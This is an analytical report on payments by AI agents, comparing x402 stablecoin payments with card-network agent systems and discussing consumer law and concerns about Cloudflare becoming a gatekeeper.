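Even the number of x402 payments is uncertain. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer authorized the same way, because the web request that prompted it isn't recorded there. Analysts have to guess which transfers are x402 payments from the facilitator that submitted them. The Chainalysis total for the end of September is only about 1.8 million higher than the number Ling and colleagues had reached by 23 June. Different counting rules may explain some of this, but such a small increase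 is hard to reconcile with rapid growth over the summer.

More recent measurements also show little money reaching known sellers. x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026) traced $32,900 of payments on Base to catalogued sellers in the 30 days to 12 October, from 5,620 buyers who spent an average of less than $6 each. This is a minimum, since the tracker covers only part of the market, but ten times as much would still be only about $4 million a year.

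The number of buyers seems to be growing. x402intel's *New on-chain record* (2026) put it at 16,000 on 20 November, up from 13,000 earlier. It is less certain that they come back. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, which covers x402 and several other payment systems for agents, found that 19,701 of 39,843 paying addresses had paid only once. Another 446 addresses made 87% of all payments. A one-time payer could be an agent that tried an API and moved on, as Papper hopes agents will, or a developer testing whether the payment worked.

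## Buying goods: card networks compared with stablecoin wallets

Known x402 sellers mostly deal in data and computing. For physical goods, such as an $80 pair of shoes, a card is the better way for an agent to pay, mainly because the buyer can dispute the charge. Card companies have spent the past two years adapting their systems to agents, and by November 2026 some consumers could use the adapted systems.

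### What an $80 pair of shoes needs besides payment

Suppose a runner asks an agent to buy a certain pair of shoes in size 9, listed at $80. Cloudflare's August launch covers little of what the purchase needs:

| What the purchase needs | Who usually provides it | What Cloudflare's launch offers |
|---|---|---|
| The right size in stock | The shop | Nothing |
| A delivery address | The buyer | Nothing, since a handle identifies an account and not a home |
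| Sales tax and delivery charge | The shop, once it knows the address | Nothing |
| Payment | A card company or wallet | A wallet that has not opened |
| Delivery | The shop and a carrier | Nothing |
| Return and refund | The shop | Nothing, though a shop could send a refund to the planned wallet |

Cloudflare designed the wallet for APIs and content, which explains these gaps, but they still affect payment for goods. With 8% sales tax and $6 for delivery, the shoes cost $92.40, so a wallet with an $80 transaction limit would reject the payment. The shop also can't quote that total in its first x402 reply, because it doesn't have the delivery address yet. The agent would first have to fill a basket and give the address in a separate step.

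Ordinary x402 payments also make it harder to handle items that sell out. A shop that takes cards can check that the buyer has the money when they place the order, then charge the card when it ships the item. An ordinary x402 payment moves the money immediately, so the shop has to send a refund if someone else has just bought the last one.

### How Visa and Mastercard handle agents

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. According to VentureBeat, Visa first vets an agent and then gives it a signing key. When the agent visits a shop, it signs its requests in much the same way as with Web Bot Auth, on which the protocol builds. Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* lists what the shop learns:

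- whether a trusted agent wants to look at a particular product or buy it
- whether the agent's owner already has an account or has dealt with the shop before
- payment details, if the agent chooses to send them.

This is more useful to a shoe shop than a signature alone, because the shop can connect the order to an existing customer. But the first item only describes what the agent intends to do. Proof that the runner approved these shoes at this price has to come from the app where the runner gave the instruction.

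Cloudflare worked with Visa on the protocol, and Cohen called it "a vital step" in Visa's announcement. The same month, Cloudflare announced similar work with Mastercard and American Express. Cloudflare was helping card companies identify shopping agents ten months before it announced its own stablecoin wallet.

Consumers can't sign up for the protocol directly, but they can use Visa's tools through AI companies that have adopted them. PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported in October that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected that number to double in the coming months.

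Eco, a stablecoin company that publishes guides to rival systems, describes how Mastercard Agent Pay builds the limits into the payment. A cardholder enrols an agent through their bank and chooses how much it can spend in a session, which merchants it can pay and how long the permission lasts. Mastercard then issues a payment token, a substitute card number that carries those limits. When the agent tries to buy the shoes, Mastercard checks the limits before approving the payment. The shop's payment processor receives the token through the normal card system and never gets the real card number.

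These limits resemble the ones Cloudflare plans, but Mastercard has added a record of what the cardholder asked for. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google and announced in March 2026, links the buyer's identity, instructions and purchase in one tamper-resistant record, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. In a dispute, the buyer, shop and bank could consult this record. If the runner asked for size 9 and the agent ordered size 7, it should show the mismatch.

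Access to Agent Pay depends on the cardholder's bank. Eco names Citi and US Bank as the first to support it and says Agent Pay is expanding worldwide during 2026. ATXP's *Verifiable Intent* reports that Mastercard and the Spanish bank Santander completed Europe's first live payment by an AI agent in March. The payment shows that the system can work, but Santander's customers may not yet have access to it.

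### Buying through ChatGPT

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, developed by OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, gives agents a standard way to handle much of what a wallet leaves out of a purchase. It covers the basket, discounts, delivery options and address checks, according to xpay's *ACP — Agentic Commerce Protocol*.

In the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the buyer saves a card in ChatGPT. OpenAI sends the payment details and a spending allowance to the shop's payment processor, which returns a single-use payment token. OpenAI passes this token to the shop, which completes the sale as it would any other. The payment company Checkout.com also requires a billing address and fraud-risk signals, according to its *Agentic Commerce Protocol* documentation. A shop can accept or decline individual agents or orders.

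The first product built on the protocol, ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, did poorly. Eco writes that OpenAI retired it in March 2026, after only about a dozen merchants using the shop software Shopify had gone live. The protocol itself continued. On 11 November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) described OpenAI as now concentrating on helping people find products.

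Two days later, OpenAI was back in payments with ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes a purchase like this:

1. The buyer adds a card once.
2. The agent prepares an order.
3. The buyer reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the order with a check such as Face ID.
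4. The wallet records what the buyer approved.
5. The card network issues a payment token with its own card number, security code and expiry date.
6. The shop charges the token and sends the goods.

When an agent pays with ChatGPT Wallet, neither the shop nor the agent sees the real card number. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says businesses can accept these payments with their existing systems, which removes one of the obstacles Instant Checkout faced. The wallet is open to American adults who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro and have an eligible US card. They use it through dots, OpenAI's personal agents. OpenAI takes no cut of purchases for now.

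Approving every order protects the buyer but limits what the agent can do alone. If the shoes sell out within minutes and the runner is asleep, the agent can't buy them. OpenAI expects users to eventually let agents handle entire purchases, within limits on spending, product category or time.

### Buying through Google

Google's equivalent is the Universal Commerce Protocol, which it introduced with Shopify in January 2026. At first, the protocol could handle only one item at a time. Search Engine Journal's *Google's UCP Update* (2026) reports that Google added baskets, live product information and loyalty benefits in March. An agent could then check whether a shop had a particular size in stock before trying to order it.

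Universal Cart, which runs on this protocol, opened in the United States in mid-October. It keeps products from several shops in one basket inside Google Search and the Gemini app. *Google launches Universal Cart in the US* (Constantin, 2026) lists Nike, Target and Walmart among the participating retailers. Each shop remains the legal seller and handles confirmations and support. The buyer pays inside the cart with Google Pay or continues to the shop's website (Southern, 2026, *Google's Universal Cart Is Live*).

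*Google AI Mode and Gemini Direct Checkout Launches in Canada* (Quintet, 2026) reports that Canadians could buy from shops including Lululemon and Simons by early November. Google plans to expand to Australia and Britain but has not mentioned the European Union. The European Commission fined Google in July, partly for favouring its own shopping results, which gives the company a reason to be cautious there.

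Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a buyer's consent in signed orders called mandates. PPC Land describes three kinds. An Intent Mandate records the conditions under which an agent may buy, such as "size 9, under $95, this week". A Cart Mandate records the buyer's approval of a specific basket. A Payment Mandate indicates to the card network that an AI agent took part. The system therefore works whether the buyer is looking at the screen or away, but without a Cart Mandate, the Intent Mandate shows only that the runner approved shoes of this kind, not the specific pair.

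### PayBox, a wallet with both kinds of money

MoonPay's PayBox is the closest rival to Cloudflare Wallets that people can already use. It holds both cards and stablecoins, and it can pay over x402. Claude users add PayBox from the list of connectors in their settings, then fund it from a bank account or with cryptocurrency (Fortune, 2026). PayBox went live on 28 July, and the later version for Grok is available globally (Fortune, 2026).

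The AI assistant prepares the order, and the user approves it with a passkey, a credential that a phone or computer typically unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Each approval works for one transaction. Users can also switch to an autonomous setting that lets the assistant spend without asking, within limits they choose. They need the passkey again to change those limits, so a manipulated assistant can't raise them.

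Sellers see different information for card and stablecoin payments. For cards, PayBox uses Visa's system for agents, so even MoonPay doesn't see the full card details, according to Finovate. A seller that takes stablecoins sees a payment from a wallet address. Because PayBox also supports cards, a shop that doesn't accept stablecoins can still sell to its users. MoonPay says the first connected services cover restaurant bookings, travel and major online retailers.

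### Cards and stablecoins compared

| | Card payment by an agent | Stablecoin payment over x402 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sensible payment | A few dollars, unless the seller combines purchases | About a cent |
| Fees | 2.9% plus $0.30 at Stripe's standard US price | About a quarter of a cent in gas on Base, plus any service or conversion fees |
| Reversal | The buyer can ask the bank to dispute the charge | The seller has to send the money back |
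| Proof of consent | Approval of one order, or a record of the buyer's limits | A signature covering the amount and recipient, but not the goods |
| Seller acceptance | Most online shops take cards, but some block agents | Mostly sellers of data, APIs and AI services |
| Availability | ChatGPT Wallet for US Pro subscribers; Google's checkout in the US and Canada; PayBox | PayBox and other wallets; Cloudflare's has not opened |

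Some shops block AI agents, so customers have to place card orders there themselves. Constantin reports that United Airlines announced in November that it would stop agents from booking tickets, and that Amazon doesn't let them buy on its site. Other shops block agents by accident, or their fraud software flags legitimate orders as made with stolen cards. OpenAI has published instructions for letting its agents through and is working with fraud-detection companies, so more shops may accept their orders.

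The choice looks different for each of three purchases:

| Purchase | Card fee | Average gas on Base | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data query, $0.01 | $0.30 | $0.0026 | Stablecoin |
| One month of a service, $20 | $0.88 | $0.0026 | Depends on the buyer |
| Shoes, $80 | $2.62 | $0.0026 | Card |

A small allowance in a stablecoin wallet is clearly the better fit for the data query. It avoids the card fee and the need for a face scan to approve a one-cent payment, and a failed query costs the buyer almost nothing.

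For the monthly service, the seller would pay $10.56 a year in card fees, compared with about three cents in gas. But a card is often more convenient, because the seller can charge it every month without the buyer doing anything. With x402, the agent has to come back and pay each time. The agent can easily cancel by not paying, but an empty wallet could also cut off a service that the owner needs. A developer buying an API might prefer the stablecoin, while a household will probably stay with the card that the service already accepts.

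A buyer's approval of one month of service in January doesn't show that they still wanted it in December. The record of consent should include the monthly price and how long the permission lasts.

With the shoes, the question is whether the lower fee is worth giving up the right to dispute the charge. Suppose the shop passes its whole $2.62 saving on to buyers who pay in stablecoins. If something goes wrong and the shop refuses to help, those buyers lose their money, while buyers who paid by card get it back. The discount is worth taking only if the chance of this is below:

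$2.62 ÷ $80 = 3.3%

That is about one order in 30. A well-known shop is probably safer than that, so a stablecoin discount there could be a good deal. But an agent that searches the whole web may pick a shop its owner has never heard of, where the risk could easily be higher. Without a discount, the owner gets nothing in return for giving up the right to dispute the purchase.

### When the agent buys the wrong thing

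"The wrong shoes" can mean several things, and each calls for a different remedy:

| What happened | Buyer who paid by card | Buyer who paid in stablecoins |
|---|---|---|
| The shop sent the wrong shoes, or none | Can dispute the charge if the shop won't help | Depends on the shop, or has to go to court |
| The agent ordered the wrong size and the buyer approved it | Depends mainly on the right to return goods | The same |
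| The agent exceeded its permission | May have a claim, depending on where the limit was set | Probably has to persuade the seller or wallet company |
| A thief used the agent's means of payment | Has strong legal protection | Protection depends on the wallet and the country |

In the second row, the record of consent helps the shop. If the runner used Face ID to approve a screen that said "size 7", the bank can see that the shop delivered what the customer ordered. OpenAI says buyers keep their card's protections for "eligible disputes", such as a defective item. A size the buyer approved by mistake is unlikely to qualify.

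A buyer who pays in stablecoins has no bank to appeal to, but a marketplace could hold the money until the parcel arrives. An ordinary x402 payment doesn't include that protection, so a buyer who wants it has to find a service that adds it.

#### American rules

In nearly every American state, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets a computer program form a contract for the person using it, even if that person never reviewed the order. That person therefore can't cancel the purchase simply by saying the agent made it.

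Federal law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But use counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder received no benefit. Someone who gave the agent a card and asked it to shop will find it hard to argue that a purchase was unauthorised, especially if they received the goods.

Debit cards are riskier. Under Regulation E, which covers electronic payments from bank accounts, a customer who gives someone else a card is normally liable for what that person spends, even beyond what the customer allowed, until the customer tells the bank that the permission has ended. The rule was written for people, but a bank could apply the same reasoning to an agent. A payment token with a firm limit is therefore much safer than a card number pasted into a chat, because the bank can refuse any payment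 over the limit.

Credit card holders can also dispute goods that never arrived or weren't what the seller agreed to deliver, usually within 60 days of the statement. The card networks' rules often protect buyers more than the law does. Neither gives buyers a general right to return shoes that the shop described correctly, so an American agent should check the return policy before it orders.

Buyers have weaker protection when they pay with stablecoins. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in January 2025 to interpret Regulation E as covering some stablecoin accounts, but withdrew the proposal that May. A stablecoin wallet may therefore not carry the same protection as a bank account.

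#### European and British rules

Shoppers in the European Union and Britain have a simpler remedy for shoes in the wrong size. They can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of receiving the goods, without giving a reason, and the shop must refund them, though they may have to pay for return postage. This right applies whatever the payment method, including stablecoins. It is less useful if the shop is in another country and ignores the law.

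European payment law treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented in the way agreed with their bank or other payment provider. If a customer denies authorising a payment, the provider has to show that the payment was properly authenticated, and a record that someone used the card isn't always enough. British rules are similar.

It therefore matters where the customer sets a spending limit. If the bank agreed to an $80 cap but let through a $200 payment, the customer has a good argument that the payment was unauthorised. If the customer only typed "under $80" into a chatbot, the bank never knew about the cap, and the complaint is about the chatbot. Courts have not settled how far this reasoning applies to AI agents.

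European banks also generally have to verify a customer's identity with two factors for an online payment and link the approval to a specific amount and payee. ChatGPT Wallet's approval screen would suit that rule fairly well. The rule is harder to meet when an agent can choose any shop later, at any price up to a limit, although some small, low-risk and recurring payments are exempt.

British credit card holders have an extra legal right against the card company when an item costs more than £100. Someone buying $80 shoes wouldn't have that right and would have to rely on the card network's dispute process, which the law doesn't guarantee.

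In 2025, the European Banking Authority advised national regulators to treat some stablecoin transfers that companies make for customers as payment services, and to require a payment services licence for them from March 2026. That could give those companies' customers some of the protections that bank customers have. People who hold their own keys have no provider to claim against. Cloudflare has not said who will hold the keys to its wallets, so European customers can't yet tell whether these protections could apply to them.

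### How many people let agents buy

There is little independent evidence on how much agents buy from shops. Most published numbers come from companies that sell the tools, and many measure interest instead of purchases.

According to a Visa report, 66% of consumers had used AI in the past three months, and 92% of those who used it for shopping liked it. Someone who asked a chatbot which running shoes suit flat feet could count in both figures without having let an agent buy anything. The report also cites a 1,200% rise in web traffic from generative AI, but a click from a chatbot to a shop usually means that a person, not an agent, will do any buying.

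Mastercard (2026) cites a survey by the research firm Gartner, with the headline that consumers want AI to help them shop but don't want it to make purchase decisions. Mastercard has an interest in agents that buy, so it probably would have preferred a different finding. However, the headline alone doesn't include the sample size or question wording, and people's answers may change once they have tried a product that works.

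HUMAN Security's figure for agent activity at checkouts, 2.4% in May 2026, comes closer to measuring behaviour. But it covers only the company's customers, and a visit to a checkout isn't a completed order. The figure also predates both ChatGPT Wallet and Universal Cart.

The failure of Instant Checkout is weak evidence of low demand, because so few shops took part that most users who wanted to buy something couldn't have done so. Visa's nearly 50 partners don't show that demand is high, since a company can connect to a payment system that its customers rarely use.

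ChatGPT Wallet won't soon show how much people buy through agents either, because it is open only to American adults on the Pro plan. ChatGPT as a whole had nearly 100 million paying users at the end of September, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). The card networks may be the first to have good numbers, because systems such as Google's Payment Mandates label purchases that involved an agent. A count of completed orders, with the share that buyers returned or disputed, would be far more useful than another survey of who has tried AI.

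## Cloudflare's role on both sides of the sale

An agent that buys rainfall records could soon depend on Cloudflare at every step. Cloudflare's filter would let it onto the seller's site, a cloudflare.pay handle would identify its owner's account, a Cloudflare wallet would pay, and Cloudflare's gateway would quote the price and release the records. Cloudflare could use its strength in one of these roles to win business in the others, until buyers and sellers found it hard to go elsewhere, though for now only the filter gives it much power.

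### What Cloudflare does and what it could do

| Role | What Cloudflare does now | What it could do later |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering agents | Sorts bots into classes, which site owners allow or block | Treat its own customers' agents more kindly than others |
| Naming agents | Reserves handles | Encourage sites to demand a handle |
| Supplying wallets | Nothing yet | Favour its own digital dollar |
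| Running the sellers' gate | Operates a closed beta | Give better terms to buyers who use its wallet |

The last column lists things Cloudflare might be tempted to do, none of which it has announced. The one involving a digital dollar is closest to a real plan, since Cloudflare (2025) has said it intends to issue one, called NET Dollar.

Cloudflare's bot filter already helps its payment gate. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and AWS Embed x402 Agent Payments at the Edge* quotes a Hacker News commenter, cphoover, who asked why a bot would pay if the site can't tell it from a person and serves people for free. A payment gate therefore needs a good bot filter. Cloudflare has one, while a payments company with no network of its own would have to persuade each site to install one.

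A similar link could develop between the filter and the handle. If shops troubled by anonymous agents started asking for handles, more owners would reserve them. A handle comes from the same account as the planned wallet, so many of those owners would probably use the wallet too, and more buyers with money would attract more sellers to the gateway. The wallet step is the least certain, because the gateway uses x402. An owner could show a Cloudflare handle and still pay from another company's wallet, unless Cloudflare tied the two together.

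Through the gate, Cloudflare would also see what agents buy and at what price they give up. Internet Governance Project's *Cloudflare declares content independence* (2025) argued that Cloudflare could sell data about crawlers to publishers and AI companies, and become the "content API layer" of the web. That argument was about pay per crawl, and records of agents' purchases would be more valuable than records of crawlers' visits.

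Cloudflare also sells through its own gate, and its AI Gateway was among the first sellers. Galilee and colleagues promise that the company uses the same tools as its customers, with "no privileged path". Their post doesn't describe any outside check on that promise.

### Reactions to the launch

Several people on Hacker News thought the announcement was mainly about identity. According to InfoQ, one commenter, eddythompson80, argued that an identity assigned by one company's system means nothing on an unrelated website. Sites can accept each other's logins through OIDC federation, but he considers this too complex for ordinary sites and says they never agreed on a provider because "there are like 40". He thinks the need is real and that a company that met it would gain "a lot of power and control over the internet and AI use in general".

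Another commenter, wxw, considered the tools useful and thought a team that already runs its agents on Cloudflare may as well take the wallet too. Ycros complained that Cloudflare keeps inserting itself between everything, and nater5000 replied that a company selling products in its own market, to customers who clearly want them, needs no further explanation. These views are compatible, because the convenience wxw describes is a good reason to adopt the wallet and would also make leaving harder.

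Publishers have mostly welcomed the payment gates, according to The Sociable's *Cloudflare and AWS push for a new payment model* (2026). A small publisher can't make a large AI company pay, but a network that blocks or charges for thousands of publishers might. Publishers' gain therefore depends on many of them relying on one network, a concentration that worries others. In *Cloudflare is building an app store for the web*, Kenney, the chief technology officer of Louder, called the earlier controls for charging crawlers both a win for independent publishers and a sign that Cloudflare might become a gatekeeper.

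The Sociable also reports that independent developers fear charges will favour rich AI companies. At one cent a page, reading a million pages costs $10,000, which a large AI company could easily afford but a hobbyist couldn't. Bright Data's *One Gatekeeper Is Too Many* accuses Cloudflare of trying to become a toll booth for public information. Bright Data's business is collecting web data, so it would have to pay these charges.

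People who work on agent identity are split over who should vouch for agents. In the IETF slides *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a Google participant argued that anti-abuse systems look for automation, so agents are "guilty by association" and will need special treatment. Somebody has to decide which agents get it. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, praised signed requests as the right long-term tool but objected that Cloudflare's version makes the company the "arbiter and on-ramp". The security blogger ericlaw complained about the launch itself after mistaking the reservation site for a phishing attempt.

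Some analysts doubt there is much to control. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, said it was fair to ask whether Cloudflare had built the Monetization Gateway first and then looked for a problem it could solve. InfoQ notes that earlier micropayment schemes such as Flattr failed because people had to opt in and too few did. It says this time is different because programs can make thousands of tiny payments without the annoyance a person would feel, and because large networks are building the payment step in. A commenter called Babelfish still expected AI companies to use free data instead. Hungryhobbit replied that programming documentation, which agents need every day, is harder to replace.

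The market is certainly small, and a company that controlled all of it would have little power over anyone. *Cloudflare Wants to Control the Identity and Money Layer for Agent Commerce* (Vaughn, 2026) cites Artemis Analytics' figure of about $28,000 a day in real x402 business. The article appears to be machine-written, but the figure is within the range that Ling and colleagues' blockchain study allows.

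Competition regulators don't appear to have commented on cloudflare.pay. Cloudflare has itself urged Britain's Competition and Markets Authority to require its rival Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI. It argues that Google uses a role websites can't avoid to get its way in another, and Cloudflare's critics make a similar argument about Cloudflare. Google's single crawler already puts websites in that position, but Cloudflare's handle does not.

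### Cloudflare's answers

Galilee and colleagues share some of the critics' fear. They warn of a future in which a few companies own discovery, identity and payments, and everyone else has to go through them. They write that Cloudflare is "one option, not the whole stack", but also that it "sits in the middle of all of this by design". They give four reasons to trust the company in that position, some stronger than others.

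#### Optional identity

Agents can keep their handles to themselves, but Papper also writes that merchants will be able to "enforce identification requirements".

How much this matters depends on how many sites do it. Suppose one in ten of the sites behind Cloudflare required a handle. Cloudflare serves about 20% of the web, so that would be 2% of all sites. If an agent without a handle tried 50 sites chosen at random, the chance of at least one refusal would be:

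1 − 0.98^50 = 64%

On average, though, the agent would lose access to only one site in 50, which most owners could accept. If half of Cloudflare's sites required a handle, it would lose access to five in 50. The choice to go without a handle would disappear sooner for an owner who needs one particular seller.

Tax could push sellers towards requiring names even if Cloudflare never does. A commenter, mixedbit, asked whom a seller should invoice for a stablecoin payment and how much value-added tax to charge. InfoQ explains that European sellers may need to know the buyer's country to calculate the tax, and that neither Cloudflare nor Amazon has dealt with this. A handle in its present form wouldn't solve the problem, because it shows neither a country nor a legal name.

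Cloudflare also backs Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), an anonymous credential system it announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Galilee and colleagues describe a site that already knows a person, for example from past purchases, issuing a token that the person's agent can show to another site as evidence that someone has vouched for them. If shops accept such tokens, an agent could gain their trust without a permanent name.

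Anonymous proofs also carry a risk. PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'* quotes a warning, apparently Cloudflare's own, that "what gets proven can expand". A site might first ask for proof of good behaviour and later require an account with a particular company. Search Engine Journal adds that PACT would give Cloudflare more control over the systems agents depend on.

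#### Open standards

Cloudflare's strongest point is that any company can use x402 and Web Bot Auth without Cloudflare's permission, and competitors do. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that Visa's and Mastercard's systems for shopping agents both use Web Bot Auth. Amazon's gate uses both Web Bot Auth and x402.

But even with an open way to sign requests, a site still has to decide whose signatures to trust. Cloudflare vets the bots it calls verified, according to Lee in *The age of agents*. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare’s troubling shift from guardian to gatekeeper* objects that the company alone updates its list of AI bots to block, and asks whether a new crawler that competed with a Cloudflare partner might conveniently end up on it. The article gives no example of this, but a small operator whose agent was listed would lose access to many sites at once.

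Cloudflare also publishes a list of bots it trusts, in an open format that servers outside its network can read. Publishing the list makes Cloudflare's judgements easier to inspect, but could extend their influence if other sites adopted the list instead of vetting bots themselves.

#### Direct payment

Because buyers pay sellers directly, a seller whose account Cloudflare closed tomorrow would keep everything it had earned through the gateway.

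Cloudflare's gateway lets the company control whether an agent sees a price and whether it gets the records after paying. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (2026) notes that Cloudflare will also run the buyer's wallet and the service that converts ordinary money into stablecoins. Cloudflare may also hold the keys to the buyer's balance.

Coinbase may have more power than Cloudflare over the payment itself. InfoQ reports that Cloudflare's and Amazon's gates both require Coinbase's facilitator, which also screens payments for legal compliance. A buyer that failed this screening presumably could not pay at either gate.

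#### Rules set by site owners

Site owners can override Cloudflare's defaults for which bots to admit, but many never do, so Cloudflare in effect decides for them. Cloudflare also classifies the bots, so an owner who blocks training crawlers is relying on Cloudflare to identify them correctly.

The seller picks Cloudflare, and every agent that visits has to deal with that choice, even though the agent's owner has no say in it. Phone networks have a similar problem, because whichever phone company a caller chooses, they can reach a person only through the company that person uses.

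### Amazon's gate and other competitors

Amazon Web Services (AWS) released an equivalent gate in June 2026, two weeks before Cloudflare opened its waitlist:

| | Cloudflare's gateway | AWS's gate |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sell | Eligible American customers in a closed beta | Customers of CloudFront, Amazon's content delivery network |
| Payment | USDC over x402 | USDC over x402, with Stripe planned |
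| Payment networks | Base in the beta | Several, including Base and Solana |
| Charge to the seller | No published fee | No share of sales, but the usual fees for Amazon's web firewall |

AWS's gate can treat verified and unverified agents differently. AWS says the seller picks one of six actions for each group: charge, let in for free, block, count without charging, show a puzzle, or silently check for an ordinary browser. An agent can become verified without a cloudflare.pay name, either by signing its requests with Web Bot Auth or by coming from a documented network address. A seller can also try the whole process with test money.

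Amazon is a serious competitor to Cloudflare for sellers' business. In IT Brief UK, Amazon's Anoop Dawani argues that agents need common payment standards, just as the web needed HTTP. An agent that can pay at one company's gate should need little or no new software to pay at the other's. A seller unhappy with Cloudflare's terms could switch to Amazon, but it would also have to move its website's traffic.

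Agents gain less from this competition, because they still have to pass the checks of whichever provider the seller uses. AWS has its own classification of more than 650 types of bots, so a seller that switches to it changes which company assesses agents. Amazon also works on both sides of the sale, since it hosts agents through its AgentCore service. The Sociable estimates that Cloudflare and Amazon together deliver nearly a quarter of internet traffic, so agents could face two gatekeepers instead of one.

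Names and wallets are easier to find elsewhere. MoonPay's PayBox already works, and Grigera Naón reports that Circle, Stripe and Tempo have announced tools for agents to hold or spend money. A business can name its agents under its own domain or have Visa vet them, and Cloudflare also supports a naming standard from the domain company GoDaddy, according to Claw Times. An agent with one of these identities would still have to pass through Cloudflare's filter on many sites.

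Cloudflare is now trying to make agent identity a shared standard. Its position paper *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), by Bryan Becker, announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition in November. Rijo reports that the coalition will take its work to the IETF but that its members are unnamed. The resulting standard is likely to work across networks if the members include Amazon, Google and the large AI companies, but less likely to if they are all Cloudflare's own partners.

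The same paper describes a code called a Hashed User ID, which does part of the handle's job without needing a cloudflare.pay name. The code stands for one account behind a shared agent, so a site can stop one abusive user and keep serving everyone else. Sites used to be able to block intermediaries such as VPNs and ask people to visit directly. Becker wants such tools because that won't work once most visitors are agents.

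### Moving to another provider

Suppose a company has used a handle for two years, its agents buy from 200 sellers, and it decides to leave Cloudflare. It would want to take three things along:

| What it wants to move | Can it? | What would make it possible |
|---|---|---|
| The name | No. Cloudflare owns the domain and doesn't let customers transfer handles even between accounts | A name under the company's own domain |
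| Its history with sellers | Only if each seller agrees | A signed statement that links the old name to the new one |
| Its money | Probably, since Cloudflare promises withdrawals | Another wallet that supports the same stablecoin and network |

The money is the easiest part to move. If the company had $5,000 in USDC on Base, it could send the money to another wallet for less than a cent in gas, assuming Cloudflare charged no withdrawal fee and didn't restrict where the money could go.

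The history is harder to move because the sellers hold it. Each of the 200 has its own record of what the company's agent bought under the old name and whether it caused trouble. The company could use its old private key to sign a message that names its new address, which would show that the holder of the old key approved the change. Sellers' software would have to recognise such messages, and Web Bot Auth has no standard for them. Without one, the company would have to ask each seller to update its records, which would take 50 hours at 15 minutes a seller, and some sellers might still treat it as a new customer.

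Cloudflare could make this much easier by forwarding a departing customer's old handle to a new address for a year or two, but it has not offered to. Until it does, a company can limit its dependence on Cloudflare by using its own domain as its main identity with sellers, keeping its own purchase records, and holding only a few weeks' spending money in the wallet.

A seller that left Cloudflare would keep its x402 earnings, which sit in its own wallet, but would have to rebuild its prices and access rules, which Cloudflare designed the gateway to manage in one place. A seller with a single price could do that quickly, but one with hundreds of rules should keep a copy of them outside Cloudflare. It should also identify customers by its own account numbers and store the handle as just one detail in each record.
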